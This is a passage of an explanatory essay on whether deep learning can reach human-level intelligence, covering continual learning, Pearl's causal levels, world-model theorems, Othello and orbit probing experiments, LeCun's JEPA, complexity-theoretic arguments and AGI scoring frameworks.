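Sutton believes continual learning is essential to intelligence. In a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, he and David Silver of DeepMind argued that the best systems would soon have little left to learn from human text and would then have to learn from the results of their own actions. One of their examples was AlphaProof, a mathematical system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more, using a proof checker to identify the correct ones.

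He has since founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, a 2026 interview, they argue that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent's beliefs about it are approximations that need constant updating. For the same reason, they consider synthetic data "a big mistake". Sutton says that large language models account for about a quarter of intelligence. He also says that "all learning is continual", so a system that stops learning when it is released is the strange case. They aim to build a network with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, about the power a human brain uses.

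Sutton's position is consistent with *The Bitter Lesson*, even though many supporters of scaling cite that essay. He argued there that methods which learn for themselves beat methods that depend on human knowledge, and the text that language models learn from is human knowledge. He disagrees more with how companies use deep learning than with deep learning itself, since continual backpropagation is a small change to the usual training method.

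Sutton also says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. He may be right, but the 2024 experiments used small networks and didn't test for forgetting, so this is still a prediction. For now, most practical progress has come from giving the model a better memory without changing its weights, as preserved reasoning and Frieder's files do. The system that won first place for a research paper in the 2026 ARC contest also takes this approach. It keeps a complete record of what the model saw and did, and lets the model search the record with code. Vakde's transformer does change its weights for new puzzles, but it is tiny and has no earlier knowledge to lose.

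Written memory works well for things that people could also write down, such as the rules of a game or the layout of a company's software. It is less obviously suited to skills that come from thousands of small corrections, like hearing that an engine is about to fail. Developers can partly make up for this by training a new version every few months on what the old one did, but a new employee gets better at the job while doing it. The ARC games can't measure how much this matters, because each one ends before long-term learning would make a difference.

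## Does deep learning grasp causes and the physical world?

Getting better at a job partly means learning what one's actions cause. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who developed much of the mathematics of cause and effect, says in *The Seven Tools of Causal Inference, with Reflections on Machine Learning* (2019) that this understanding is necessary but not sufficient for human-level intelligence. He argues that most machine learning can't express questions about causes, let alone answer them.

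### Pearl's three levels

Pearl sorts questions into three levels, each with its own notation:

1. Association, $P(y \mid x)$, is the probability of $y$ when someone sees $x$. A customer who buys toothpaste is more likely to buy floss.
2. Intervention, $P(y \mid do(x))$, is the probability of $y$ when someone makes $x$ happen. A shop might ask what it would sell if it doubled its prices.
3. Counterfactual, $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, is the probability that $y$ would have happened under $x$, when in fact $x'$ and $y'$ happened. Joe left college after two years, and he might ask what he would earn now if he had finished.

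*Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (Zhang, Ramezani and Naeim, 2021) uses a barometer to illustrate the difference between the first two levels. A low reading means rain is more likely, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't change the weather.

The gap can mislead a hospital. *Causal Confirmation Measures* (2023) gives the success rates below for 700 real patients with kidney stones. Half had open surgery, and half had a newer treatment through a small puncture.

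| | Open surgery | Puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 93% of 87 patients | 87% of 270 patients |
| Large stones | 73% of 263 patients | 69% of 80 patients |
| All patients | 78% of 350 | 83% of 350 |

Surgery did better for small stones and for large ones, yet worse overall. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) explains why. Doctors knew the size of the stones and gave the puncture treatment mostly to patients with small ones, who were easier to cure. To estimate what would happen if everyone had the same treatment, one has to weight each group by its share of all 700 patients, which is 51% for small stones and 49% for large:

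$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{surgery})) = 0.51 \times 0.93 + 0.49 \times 0.73 = 0.83$$

$$P(\text{success} \mid do(\text{puncture})) = 0.51 \times 0.87 + 0.49 \times 0.69 = 0.78$$

The ranking is now reversed. A network trained to predict success from the treatment alone would correctly learn success rates of 78% and 83%, but a hospital that acted on those predictions would choose the worse treatment. Data from a million more patients wouldn't fix this if doctors kept choosing treatments in the same way.

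Adding stone size to the data helps only if someone knows whether to adjust for it. The calculation assumes that size affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, and that nothing else affects both. If the added variable were instead something the treatment had changed, such as blood pressure a week later, the table could have the same numbers and the unadjusted rates could be the right ones. Pearl points out that the data can neither confirm nor refute the assumption here.

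Counterfactuals are harder still, because even a perfect experiment may not settle them. Suppose a trial confirms that surgery cures 83% of patients and the puncture treatment cures 78%, and the puncture has just failed for a particular patient. Out of every 100 patients, the puncture fails for 22. Surgery would cure at least 5 of those 22, since its success rate is five points higher. But it could cure all 22, if the patients it fails are all people the puncture would have cured. So the chance that surgery would have worked for this patient could be anywhere from 23% to 100%.

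### Functions and models

Pearl concludes that a system trained only to fit observed data can learn only associations, whatever measure of success it optimises. *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) applies this to nearly all current language models and image networks, and claims that it is mathematically impossible to overcome this limit with more data or larger models.

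In a related criticism, Adnan Darwiche, a UCLA computer scientist whom Pearl cites, describes deep learning as function-fitting, which means finding a formula that turns inputs into the right outputs. What he calls a model also represents the mechanism that connects the inputs to the outputs. For example, a network might learn that alarms go off after fires. Someone who knows that smoke sets off the alarm will also expect it to sound when a guest lights a cigarette, even if they have never seen this happen. To predict this, the network would need smoke as an input and training examples that include smokers.

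Darwiche doubts that the function for human intelligence is small enough to store and learn. He doesn't deny that a function could be intelligent, and any behaviour, however clever, is a function from what someone has experienced to what they do next. His doubt about size is the part of his argument most open to attack, because a network that can't store an answer for every situation might use a compact mechanism to work the answers out. Fitting the function would then require building a model.

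### What text and action add

Pearl's limit applies to passive observation, but text contains more than observations. A table of patient records only records what happened, while the sentence "in a randomised trial, surgery worked better" reports the result of an intervention, and "doctors gave the easier cases the puncture" supplies the assumption needed to correct the records. A language model gets this information second-hand, much as a medical student does.

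*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* attributes any apparent causal reasoning in such systems to regularities in their training data. That may be true when a textbook already contains the answer, but a model might still be able to combine what it has read to answer a new question. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, noted that language models had set records on tests of causal reasoning and that researchers disagreed about whether the models were really reasoning about causes. The mathematics of the three levels can't settle that disagreement, because it doesn't cover data that describes its own causes.

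A system can learn about causes more directly by acting. Pearl writes that children learn the effects of interventions by playing with things, and that AI planners can learn them by trying out actions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) places multi-armed bandits, programs that repeatedly choose between options and learn from the rewards, at the level of intervention. DQN and AlphaZero also learned from their own actions, as do the agents that play ARC-AGI-3. Pearl's limit therefore never applied to deep learning as a whole. It is most serious for a network that learns only from recordings of other people's choices, because the recordings may leave out the reasons for those choices.

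### Why a general agent needs a world model

Two theorems from Google DeepMind suggest that agents need an internal model of the world if they are competent enough. Rodney Brooks had argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't need one, because the world is its own best model.

Richens and Everitt proved that any agent that makes near-optimal decisions under a large enough set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Their example of such a change is a doctor moving to a ward where all the patients have received an unfamiliar treatment. The doctor can't experiment on them, and has to work out how the treatment affects their diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms. The proof uses a procedure that recovers the causal model from the agent's decisions. The procedure mixes different changes in varying proportions and finds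 the points at which the agent switches from one decision to another. Those points determine the probabilities that link causes to effects.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, considered agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Suppose someone wants to find out how often pressing a button opens a door, and can only watch an agent that already knows. They could let the agent choose between two goals: press the button 100 times and have the door open at most 70 times, or have it open more than 70 times. A competent agent will pursue whichever is likelier. By varying the number 70 and watching where the agent's choice changes, the questioner can estimate the probability. If the agent handles goals of up to $n$ steps and its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible, the error in the estimated probability $\hat{P}$ is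 limited:

$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For an event with a true probability of 0.5 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of $n = 51$ steps and 0.03 for goals of $n = 501$ steps. Even for a rather unreliable agent, with $\delta = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.045 when $n = 501$.

Both theorems depend on strong assumptions:

| | Richens and Everitt | Richens and colleagues |
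|---|---|---|
| What the agent copes with | Changes to its environment | New goals in the same environment |
| What it must have learned | Causes and effects among everything that affects its success | The probability of each outcome of each action |
| Environment | The agent's decision does not alter it, and the best decision depends on its conditions | Finite, fully visible, with fixed rules and every state reachable |
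| Required performance | Near-optimal under every simple change to any variable, when told what has changed | A limited failure rate on goals with several steps |

The 2025 theorem doesn't apply to agents that care only about the next moment, because they can choose optimally without revealing any probabilities. Agents it does apply to may still not know about rare events, or which of two simultaneous events caused the other. Richens and colleagues tested their method in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered a fairly accurate model even from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's assumption about performance may be stricter than necessary. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that can't see everything or that act partly at random, and to less general agents.

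These theorems are a good answer to Darwiche, because they show that a function that works well enough in enough situations must contain a model. They also support Pearl's view that general intelligence requires causal knowledge. But they prove only that a world model is necessary, not that training will produce one. Richens and Everitt point out that no agent can learn a causal model that its training data doesn't determine. The theorems also show that the information in a world model is present in an agent's behaviour, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

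### Othello

The best-known experiment on whether networks learn world models uses Othello, a board game in which players place discs on an 8 × 8 board and turn over their opponent's. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes a small language model that learned to predict legal moves from lists of moves, without access to a board or the rules.

The researchers then trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict the contents of each square from the first network's internal activity. The probe was highly accurate, so the activity contained the position of the discs. When the researchers altered the activity to represent a board with a different disc on one square, the first network's predicted moves changed to match. Richens and Everitt consider this strong evidence, partly because the predictions changed correctly even for boards unlike any in the training data.

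At first, only a fairly complicated probe could find the board. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explains that earlier probes had classified discs as black or white, while the network represents each disc as "mine" or "yours", depending on whose turn it is. With those categories, a simple weighted sum of the network's activity is enough to recover the board.

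People use the term "world model" in several ways, and this experiment supports only one of them. *MetaOthello* (2026) distinguishes a representation of the world's current state, which the Othello network has, from a model that predicts what will happen next, which the 2025 theorem concerns. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) adds that researchers also apply the term to video generators and learned simulators.

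A network can also represent the board without using it for new tasks. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the position of the discs. A network that uses the board should give the same answer for any two lists of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect, a transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 at this, the same as a transformer with no previous training. At giving different answers for different boards, it scored 0.62, while the one without previous training scored 0.84. The Othello-trained network tended to confuse different boards that allow the same next moves, because telling them apart hadn't helped it predict the next move.

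### Planetary orbits

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether a network that predicts orbits could learn the law of gravity that explains them. Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applies to falling apples and the tides. Under this law, the force between two bodies with masses $m_1$ and $m_2$, a distance $r$ apart, is proportional to $m_1m_2/r^2$.

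Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions, even in solar systems it hadn't trained on. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet, and used a program to find the formula that best fit its predictions. If the network had learned Newton's law, this small amount of extra training should have been enough. The program found a different formula for each of five groups of solar systems, and none of them made physical sense. One was $\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$, which doesn't depend on the distance between the planet and the sun. When the same method started from the planets' true masses, velocities and positions, it found Newton's law every time.

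Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found much of the reason in *From Kepler to Newton*. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given the transformer a separate token for each interval instead of an ordinary number, with no indication that interval 3,000 lies next to interval 3,001. The transformer had to learn the layout of space from scratch, and it learned it poorly. Its internal representation of a circular orbit was a set of fuzzy clouds. It could hardly have learned a law that depends on distance without representing distances accurately.

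Liu and colleagues therefore used ordinary coordinates and added noise during training so that the network would learn to recover from its own small errors. This made its predictions more accurate, but it still learned Kepler's ellipses rather than Newton's law. When the network had the last 100 positions, its activity encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force only roughly.

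The last change was to let the network use only the two most recent positions. Newton's law needs no more than that:

$$\vec{r}_{i+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_i - \vec{r}_{i-1} - GM\frac{\vec{r}_i}{|\vec{r}_i|^3}(\Delta t)^2$$

Here $\vec{r}_i$ is the planet's position at step $i$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $GM$ is the strength of the sun's gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. With only two positions, the network couldn't fit an ellipse well, and its activity now encoded the force almost perfectly ($R^2 \approx 0.999$, where 1 is a perfect match).

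Transformers can therefore represent at least some physical laws, despite the failure in 2025. Fitting an ellipse was even a sensible method for the network with the long memory, because it gave more accurate predictions than calculating forces. But an ellipse is no help with a spacecraft that fires its engine halfway round its orbit. The force law would help there, but training for good prediction alone did not favor it. Liu and colleagues got that law by building in a small piece of knowledge about physics, that the future depends only on the immediate past. They also had to know what to look for, since the network did not produce an equation.

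These were small networks, each trained on one kind of data. A large language model's training data includes Newton's law, so the model can use the law in a calculation without rediscovering it. The orbit experiments are more informative about whether AI could find an unknown law from raw measurements than about whether it can apply a known one.

### LeCun's alternative to predicting text

Yann LeCun, whose group built LeNet-5, takes a position between the critics and the supporters of scaling. He thinks that deep learning may be enough for human-level intelligence but that predicting text is not. In his view, machines need to learn world models from video and other sensory data, the way animals and infants learn that unsupported objects fall.

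LeCun bases one of his arguments on the quantity of data a child sees. He estimates that the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, and a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. This comes to roughly 10<sup>14</sup> bytes, about as much as the text used to train the largest language models of a few years ago. Text is therefore not the only large source of data, but the comparison probably exaggerates the importance of vision. Most of what a child sees is nearly the same as what they saw a moment before, and people blind from birth understand the physical world with far less data.

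Learning from video poses a problem that learning from text doesn't. A language model can assign a probability to every possible next token, but nobody can list every possible next frame of a video. A network trained to predict the pixels tends to produce a blurred average of what might happen, and wastes capacity on details such as the movement of leaves.

LeCun's solution is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video, $x$, into a list of numbers. Another network, the predictor, uses them to predict the encoder's numbers for a hidden or future part, $y$. Training reduces the difference:

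$$L = \lVert \text{Pred}(\text{Enc}(x), a) - \text{Enc}(y) \rVert^2$$

When the system controls a robot, $a$ is the action it takes. Because the error doesn't involve pixels, the encoder can leave out whatever is unpredictable. But it could also make the error zero without learning anything useful, by producing the same numbers for every video. One way to prevent this is to encode $y$ with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which the training step doesn't adjust directly.

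To plan, the system generates many possible sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead, and takes the first action of the one that would end closest to the goal. This is reasoning about interventions in Pearl's sense, provided the predictions are right for actions the robot hasn't tried.

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs to develop such models. Richens and colleagues think their theorem favours designs like his, because if an agent has to learn a world model anyway, engineers may as well work on it directly. That is a reason to try the approach, but not to expect it to outperform a network that learns its world model as a by-product of other training.

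### Robots and driverless cars

V-JEPA 2, which LeCun's group at Meta released in 2025, was an early test of the approach on real robots. The researchers trained it on more than a million hours of Internet video, and then on 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It then controlled arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. Given pictures of the goal, it picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. This is impressive for so little robot experience, but people also had to supply pictures of the steps along the way, which a toddler wouldn't need to move a cup.

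Driverless cars have a much longer record. Waymo's cars give more than half a million rides a week on city streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (Fortune, November 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles, in which its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. A system that drives this safely must predict quite well how traffic will respond to its actions.

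The same article describes a different kind of failure, in which several Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On November 11, 2026, California barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide. Waymo says nobody was hurt. A new driver who had never seen such a closure would probably still understand why the police had blocked the road. Darwiche thought fitted functions would miss this sort of inference.

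LeCun often points out that a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours. Waymo's cars have needed far more practice, along with detailed maps and laser sensors. Their safety record is therefore good evidence that engineers can build a reliable driver around deep learning, but weaker evidence that deep learning alone acquires the understanding of roads and people that a teenager has before the first lesson.

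## Is there a proof that learning from data cannot produce human-like intelligence?

A better system can overturn an experiment's conclusion, as happened with Frostbite and the ARC puzzles, but not a mathematical proof. In 2024 van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, announced such a proof in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They say that building human-like intelligence by machine learning is "intrinsically computationally intractable", and that any AI systems created in the next few decades will be "at best decoys". They accept that human thought is a form of computation, so they don't deny that a thinking program could exist, but they say nobody can find one by learning from data in a realistic amount of time.

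### The learning problem

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. Dr. Ingenia can collect as many examples as time allows of a situation $s$ together with something a person might do in it, $b$. The examples contain no errors, and they come from a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ that covers human behaviour. Dr. Ingenia may use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet, to find a program $A$ no longer than some limit $K$. The program has to satisfy

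$$P\big(A(s)\text{ is human-like}\big) - \frac{|B_s|}{|B|} \ge \epsilon(n)$$

In this condition, $A(s)$ is what the program does in situation $s$, $n$ is the length of the situation when written in 0s and 1s, $B$ is the set of all possible behaviours, and $B_s$ is the set of behaviours a person might show in $s$. The fraction is the success rate of a program that picks a behaviour at random. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can be small, such as $1/n^2$, as long as it doesn't shrink exponentially.

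This is a very low standard. If 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 1% of the time, and a program that succeeds 1.1% of the time might pass. The method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and her co-authors chose these conditions so that if Dr. Ingenia's problem is hard, the problem facing real engineers must be harder.

### NP-hardness

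Computer scientists call a problem tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. For a problem of size $n = 100$, a method that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about 10<sup>30</sup>. A machine doing a billion billion steps a second would take about 40,000 years to finish the second method, and each increase of 1 in the problem's size would double that time.

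NP is the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. School timetabling is an example, since it is easy to check whether a timetable puts two classes in the same room at the same time. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem in NP, so a fast method for one NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but this assumption, written P ≠ NP, has not been proved.

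If the assumption is right, NP-hardness means that no fast method solves every case of a problem, but many cases may still be easy. Schools, for example, produce a timetable every year even though timetabling is NP-hard.

### How the proof works

The proof borrows a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance, which Shuichi Hirahara proved to be NP-hard in 2022. The solver receives examples of strings, each labelled 0 or 1, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program predicts the label perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which. The argument then runs as follows:

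1. Suppose a fast learning method solves Dr. Ingenia's problem.
2. Take any case of Perfect-vs-Chance, treat its strings as situations and its labels as behaviours, and give the examples to the learning method.
3. Test the resulting program on new examples. Repeat this several times and keep the best program.
4. If the best program beats chance, a perfect program must exist. If it doesn't, then almost certainly none does.
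5. This would be a fast solution to Perfect-vs-Chance. So if NP-hard problems have no fast solution, the learning method can't exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that existing AI systems are wrong in exponentially many situations, even if they look human in casual tests. They extend the conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception. They also rule out building a mind one piece at a time, because anyone who could quickly build the pieces and join them would have solved the whole problem.

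### Guerzhoy's reply

Michael Guerzhoy, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, pointed out a problem with step 2 within two months, in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable* (2024). In the description of Dr. Ingenia's task, $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is whatever distribution the Perfect-vs-Chance problem supplies. A method that learns human behaviour might fail completely on strings from that distribution, in which case step 4 gives the solver no information.

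The proof is valid if the learning method has to work on every distribution, but then it shows only that no fast method can learn everything, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learner can exploit. For example, someone's chess moves obey the rules of chess, and the photographs people look at contain edges, surfaces and objects.

Guerzhoy also argues that the proof leads to an absurd conclusion. No step depends on anything about people, so "human-like intelligence" could be replaced with "recognising the pictures in ImageNet", and the proof would then show that image recognition is intractable to learn. But a single AlexNet included the correct label in its five guesses for about 82% of images, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Van Rooij and colleagues allow that learning may work when situations are very simple, but each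 image AlexNet classifies is an input of 150,528 numbers.

They have one promising defence. They emphasise that people can apply any belief to any new problem, and can in principle compute anything computable with pen and paper. If human behaviour is that open-ended, it might include the hard cases that the proof needs. Guerzhoy doubts that people can carry out arbitrary algorithms in their heads. If they use paper, their written working can go into the training data, which may make the learning much easier. Leaving out the working can create tasks that are impossible but uninteresting, such as predicting the output of someone who encrypts messages with a secret random key. Nobody without the key could do that either, so failing wouldn't make a machine less intelligent than a person.

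Another possible repair is to consider only distributions that a computer can sample from quickly. This excludes some strange cases but keeps far too many, including distributions built from ciphers, which are also quick to run. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) restates the theorem as what it does establish, which is that some functions of this kind can't be learned efficiently under standard assumptions. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a June 2026 article from the group behind the original proof, repeats that scaling AI to human-level thought is intractable and adds that the sun will die out first. It doesn't address the objection about distributions.

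The argument therefore fails as a proof about human-like intelligence. The claim that existing systems fall short of even the theorem's low bar also looks wrong for language. DeepMind's Chinchilla had a loss of about 1.94 by Hoffmann's formula, so it typically gave a probability of around 14% to the token that came next, out of tens of thousands of possible tokens. Van Rooij and colleagues have a stronger case against people who call AGI inevitable. Guerzhoy agrees that nobody has proved it is.

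Guerzhoy (2026) also argues from evolution that if producing creatures with human-level language were intractable, then either P = NP or the evolution of such creatures on Earth was exponentially unlikely. This argument is not quite decisive, because intractability describes how quickly a problem gets harder as it grows, and evolution had to solve this problem at only one size and had hundreds of millions of years to do it.

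The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that complexity theory has any practical bearing on what AI or people can do, since its results mostly concern fully general solutions. That seems too strong, because online banking relies on certain problems being hard in practice as well as in theory. But anyone using complexity theory to argue against AGI would have to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases, which would require a precise definition of human behaviour.

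### The universal approximation theorem

Supporters of deep learning sometimes appeal to a theorem of their own. Take any continuous function $f$ on a bounded region and any margin of error $\epsilon > 0$. Then there is a neural network $g$ with a single hidden layer such that

$$|f(x) - g(x)| < \epsilon \quad \text{for every } x \text{ in the region}$$

If human behaviour is such a function, some network can imitate it to any desired accuracy. But the theorem doesn't limit how many neurons that network needs, which could be more than engineers will ever build, and it provides no way to find the weights. It also doesn't constrain what the network does outside the region.

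A network that solves a problem can exist without training being able to find it. *The subset parity learning problem much more than you wanted* describes a puzzle where this happens. Someone secretly picks some of the positions in a string of $n$ bits. The string's label is 1 if those positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise. A small network can compute this exactly, but for large $n$, gradient-based training has essentially no chance of finding the secret positions in a reasonable time. Any wrong choice of positions gives the right label exactly half the time, even if only one position is wrong, so the gradient doesn't show which choices are closer to correct. The data does contain the answer, because a program that treats the examples as equations can solve the puzzle from little more than $n$ of them.

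Universal approximation still helps make the critics' claims more precise. Guerzhoy uses it to reinterpret Pearl's argument about interventions and LeCun's about world models. A large enough network could presumably represent a world model, so both arguments amount to claims that training on text won't produce one. Many other sceptical arguments are also claims about learning.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject the appeal to universal approximation and argue that AGI is mathematically impossible. In their view, people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, and intelligence has to work in open-ended environments where the past is not a reliable sample of the future. But general intelligence means being able to do what people can do, which doesn't require predicting any particular person, even though they may well be right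 that nobody will ever predict exactly what a person does next. Human learners also face unpredictable environments and cope with them.

### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems show that, averaged over all possible functions, every learning method does equally well on inputs it hasn't seen. This seems to count against any general learner.

For example, there are eight strings of three bits, so there are 2<sup>8</sup> = 256 ways to label them with 0s and 1s. Suppose a learner has seen six of the labels. Four of the 256 labellings fit what it has seen, one for each way of labelling the remaining two strings. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets one right on average across the four labellings, so even a sophisticated network does no better than random guessing.

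The result depends on counting every labelling equally, including the vast majority that have no pattern. In the real world some patterns are much more common than others, and a learner does well if it has a suitable inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some patterns to others. Convolution provides one for photographs. Grigoryan (2026), in *Computational irreducibility and the limits of optimization*, warns against the common mistake of confusing "no algorithm is universally best" with "no better algorithm exists for my problem". The theorems also apply to brains, so if they ruled out general intelligence in machines, they would rule it out in people.

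These theorems don't support the optimists either, because they don't show that deep networks have the right bias for everything people learn. Guerzhoy accepts that nobody may ever find a good bias for AGI, but says no one has proved that finding one is impossible. More informative theorems would identify what makes some data learnable. Hirahara, whose hardness theorem underlies the 2024 proof, has a result of this kind with Nanashima. It characterises the sequences that an efficient algorithm can learn to predict as those that can be compressed item by item, using earlier items to predict later ones. Human text is at least partly compressible in this way, because a language model's loss measures this compression and falls during training.

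### What a transformer can do in one pass

Proved limits also apply to the networks people use. A transformer that answers immediately does a fixed number of layers of calculation, however long the question is. William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal showed that, with realistic numerical precision, such a transformer can solve only problems in a class called TC<sup>0</sup>. Circuits of a fixed depth and reasonable size can solve these problems if their gates can take a majority vote among their inputs. The class includes adding and multiplying long numbers, but probably not some tasks that a patient child could do.

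One of these is following a long series of swaps. Five cups stand in a row, and someone keeps exchanging two of them:

| Instruction | Order of the cups |
|---|---|
| Start | A B C D E |
| Swap positions 1 and 2 | B A C D E |
| Swap positions 2 and 5 | B E C D A |
| Swap positions 1 and 3 | C E B D A |
| Swap positions 3 and 4 | C E D B A |

The order of the swaps can change the result, so counting how often each position comes up isn't enough. A network could save time by combining the swaps in pairs in parallel, then combining those results in pairs, and so on, which takes about 10 rounds for 1,000 swaps and 20 for a million. But this method needs more rounds as the list grows, and the network has a fixed number of layers. If TC<sup>0</sup> is smaller than a neighbouring class called NC<sup>1</sup>, as complexity theorists generally assume, no transformer of fixed depth can answer correctly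 in one pass for lists of every length.

The difficulty disappears if the transformer writes down the order after each swap. Each new row depends only on the row before it and the next instruction, so every step is equally easy. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much such intermediate steps add, for a question of length $n$ and with a slight change to one standard component:

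| Intermediate steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC<sup>0</sup> |
| About $\log n$ | Slightly more |
| About $n$ | Anything that requires tracking a fixed number of possible states, including the cups |
| Up to some fixed power of $n$ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The result in the last row greatly weakens the limit as an argument against deep learning, since a transformer with enough room to write intermediate steps can do whatever a conventional program can do efficiently. Even in one pass, the limit may matter less than it seems. Twenty rounds of pairing are enough to combine a million swaps, and a large model may have enough layers for that, though training might not find the method.

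The table shows only what some setting of the weights can do, so it has the same weakness as universal approximation. Whether training can find such a setting is a harder question, but there has been some progress on it for step-by-step reasoning. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that training can find a step-by-step method on artificial tasks much like the cups, and that the method can keep working on problems longer than those in the training data.

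## How general are the systems of 2026?

No theorem settles whether deep learning can reach general intelligence, so the best evidence is what trained systems can do. Whether their abilities amount to general intelligence depends on the definition. The definition "the range of cognitive tasks that people can do or learn" doesn't specify which tasks and people count, or how well a system must perform. Researchers have proposed several more precise definitions, and the same system can meet one but not another.

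### Legg and Hutter's formula and the levels of Morris and colleagues

In 2007 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote it as a sum over every environment $\mu$ that a computer could simulate:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward, between 0 and 1, that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Some such weighting is necessary because, by the no-free-lunch theorems, an equally weighted average over all environments would give all agents about the same score.

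The formula doesn't refer to humans, so it doesn't define a score for human-level intelligence. No program can find $K$ for every environment, so nobody can calculate an agent's score exactly, and the formula is more useful for reasoning about intelligence than for testing agents.

A Google DeepMind team led by Meredith Ringel Morris proposed something more practical in 2023. It grades a system by comparing it with people:

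| Level | Performance |
|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| 2. Competent | At least the median of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone |

Morris and colleagues give a general system a level only if it performs at that level on most of a wide range of cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. A chess program can reach a high level at one task and still be narrow. They put ChatGPT at level 1, "Emerging AGI", but they didn't list the tasks, so two people could give the same system different levels.

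### *A Definition of AGI*

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and lists the tasks such an AI should be able to do. The tasks come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from a century of statistical work on which mental abilities go together, and most modern intelligence tests are based on it. The definition has ten broad abilities worth 10 points each, divided into parts worth a few points. A system's score is the sum, and 100% means AGI.

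| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Where GPT-5 scored zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Working out an unstated rule from feedback |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Remembering and altering sounds |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | Everything |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Avoiding invented facts |
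| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Visual reasoning, scanning a complex picture |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Hearing the sounds within words, rhythm, musical judgement |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten parts, such as reaction time |
| Total | 27% | 57% | |

GPT-5's scores of zero account for 30 of the 43 points it lacked. Ten of those 30 points are for storing new memories, which includes recalling yesterday's conversation or following a correction someone made last week.

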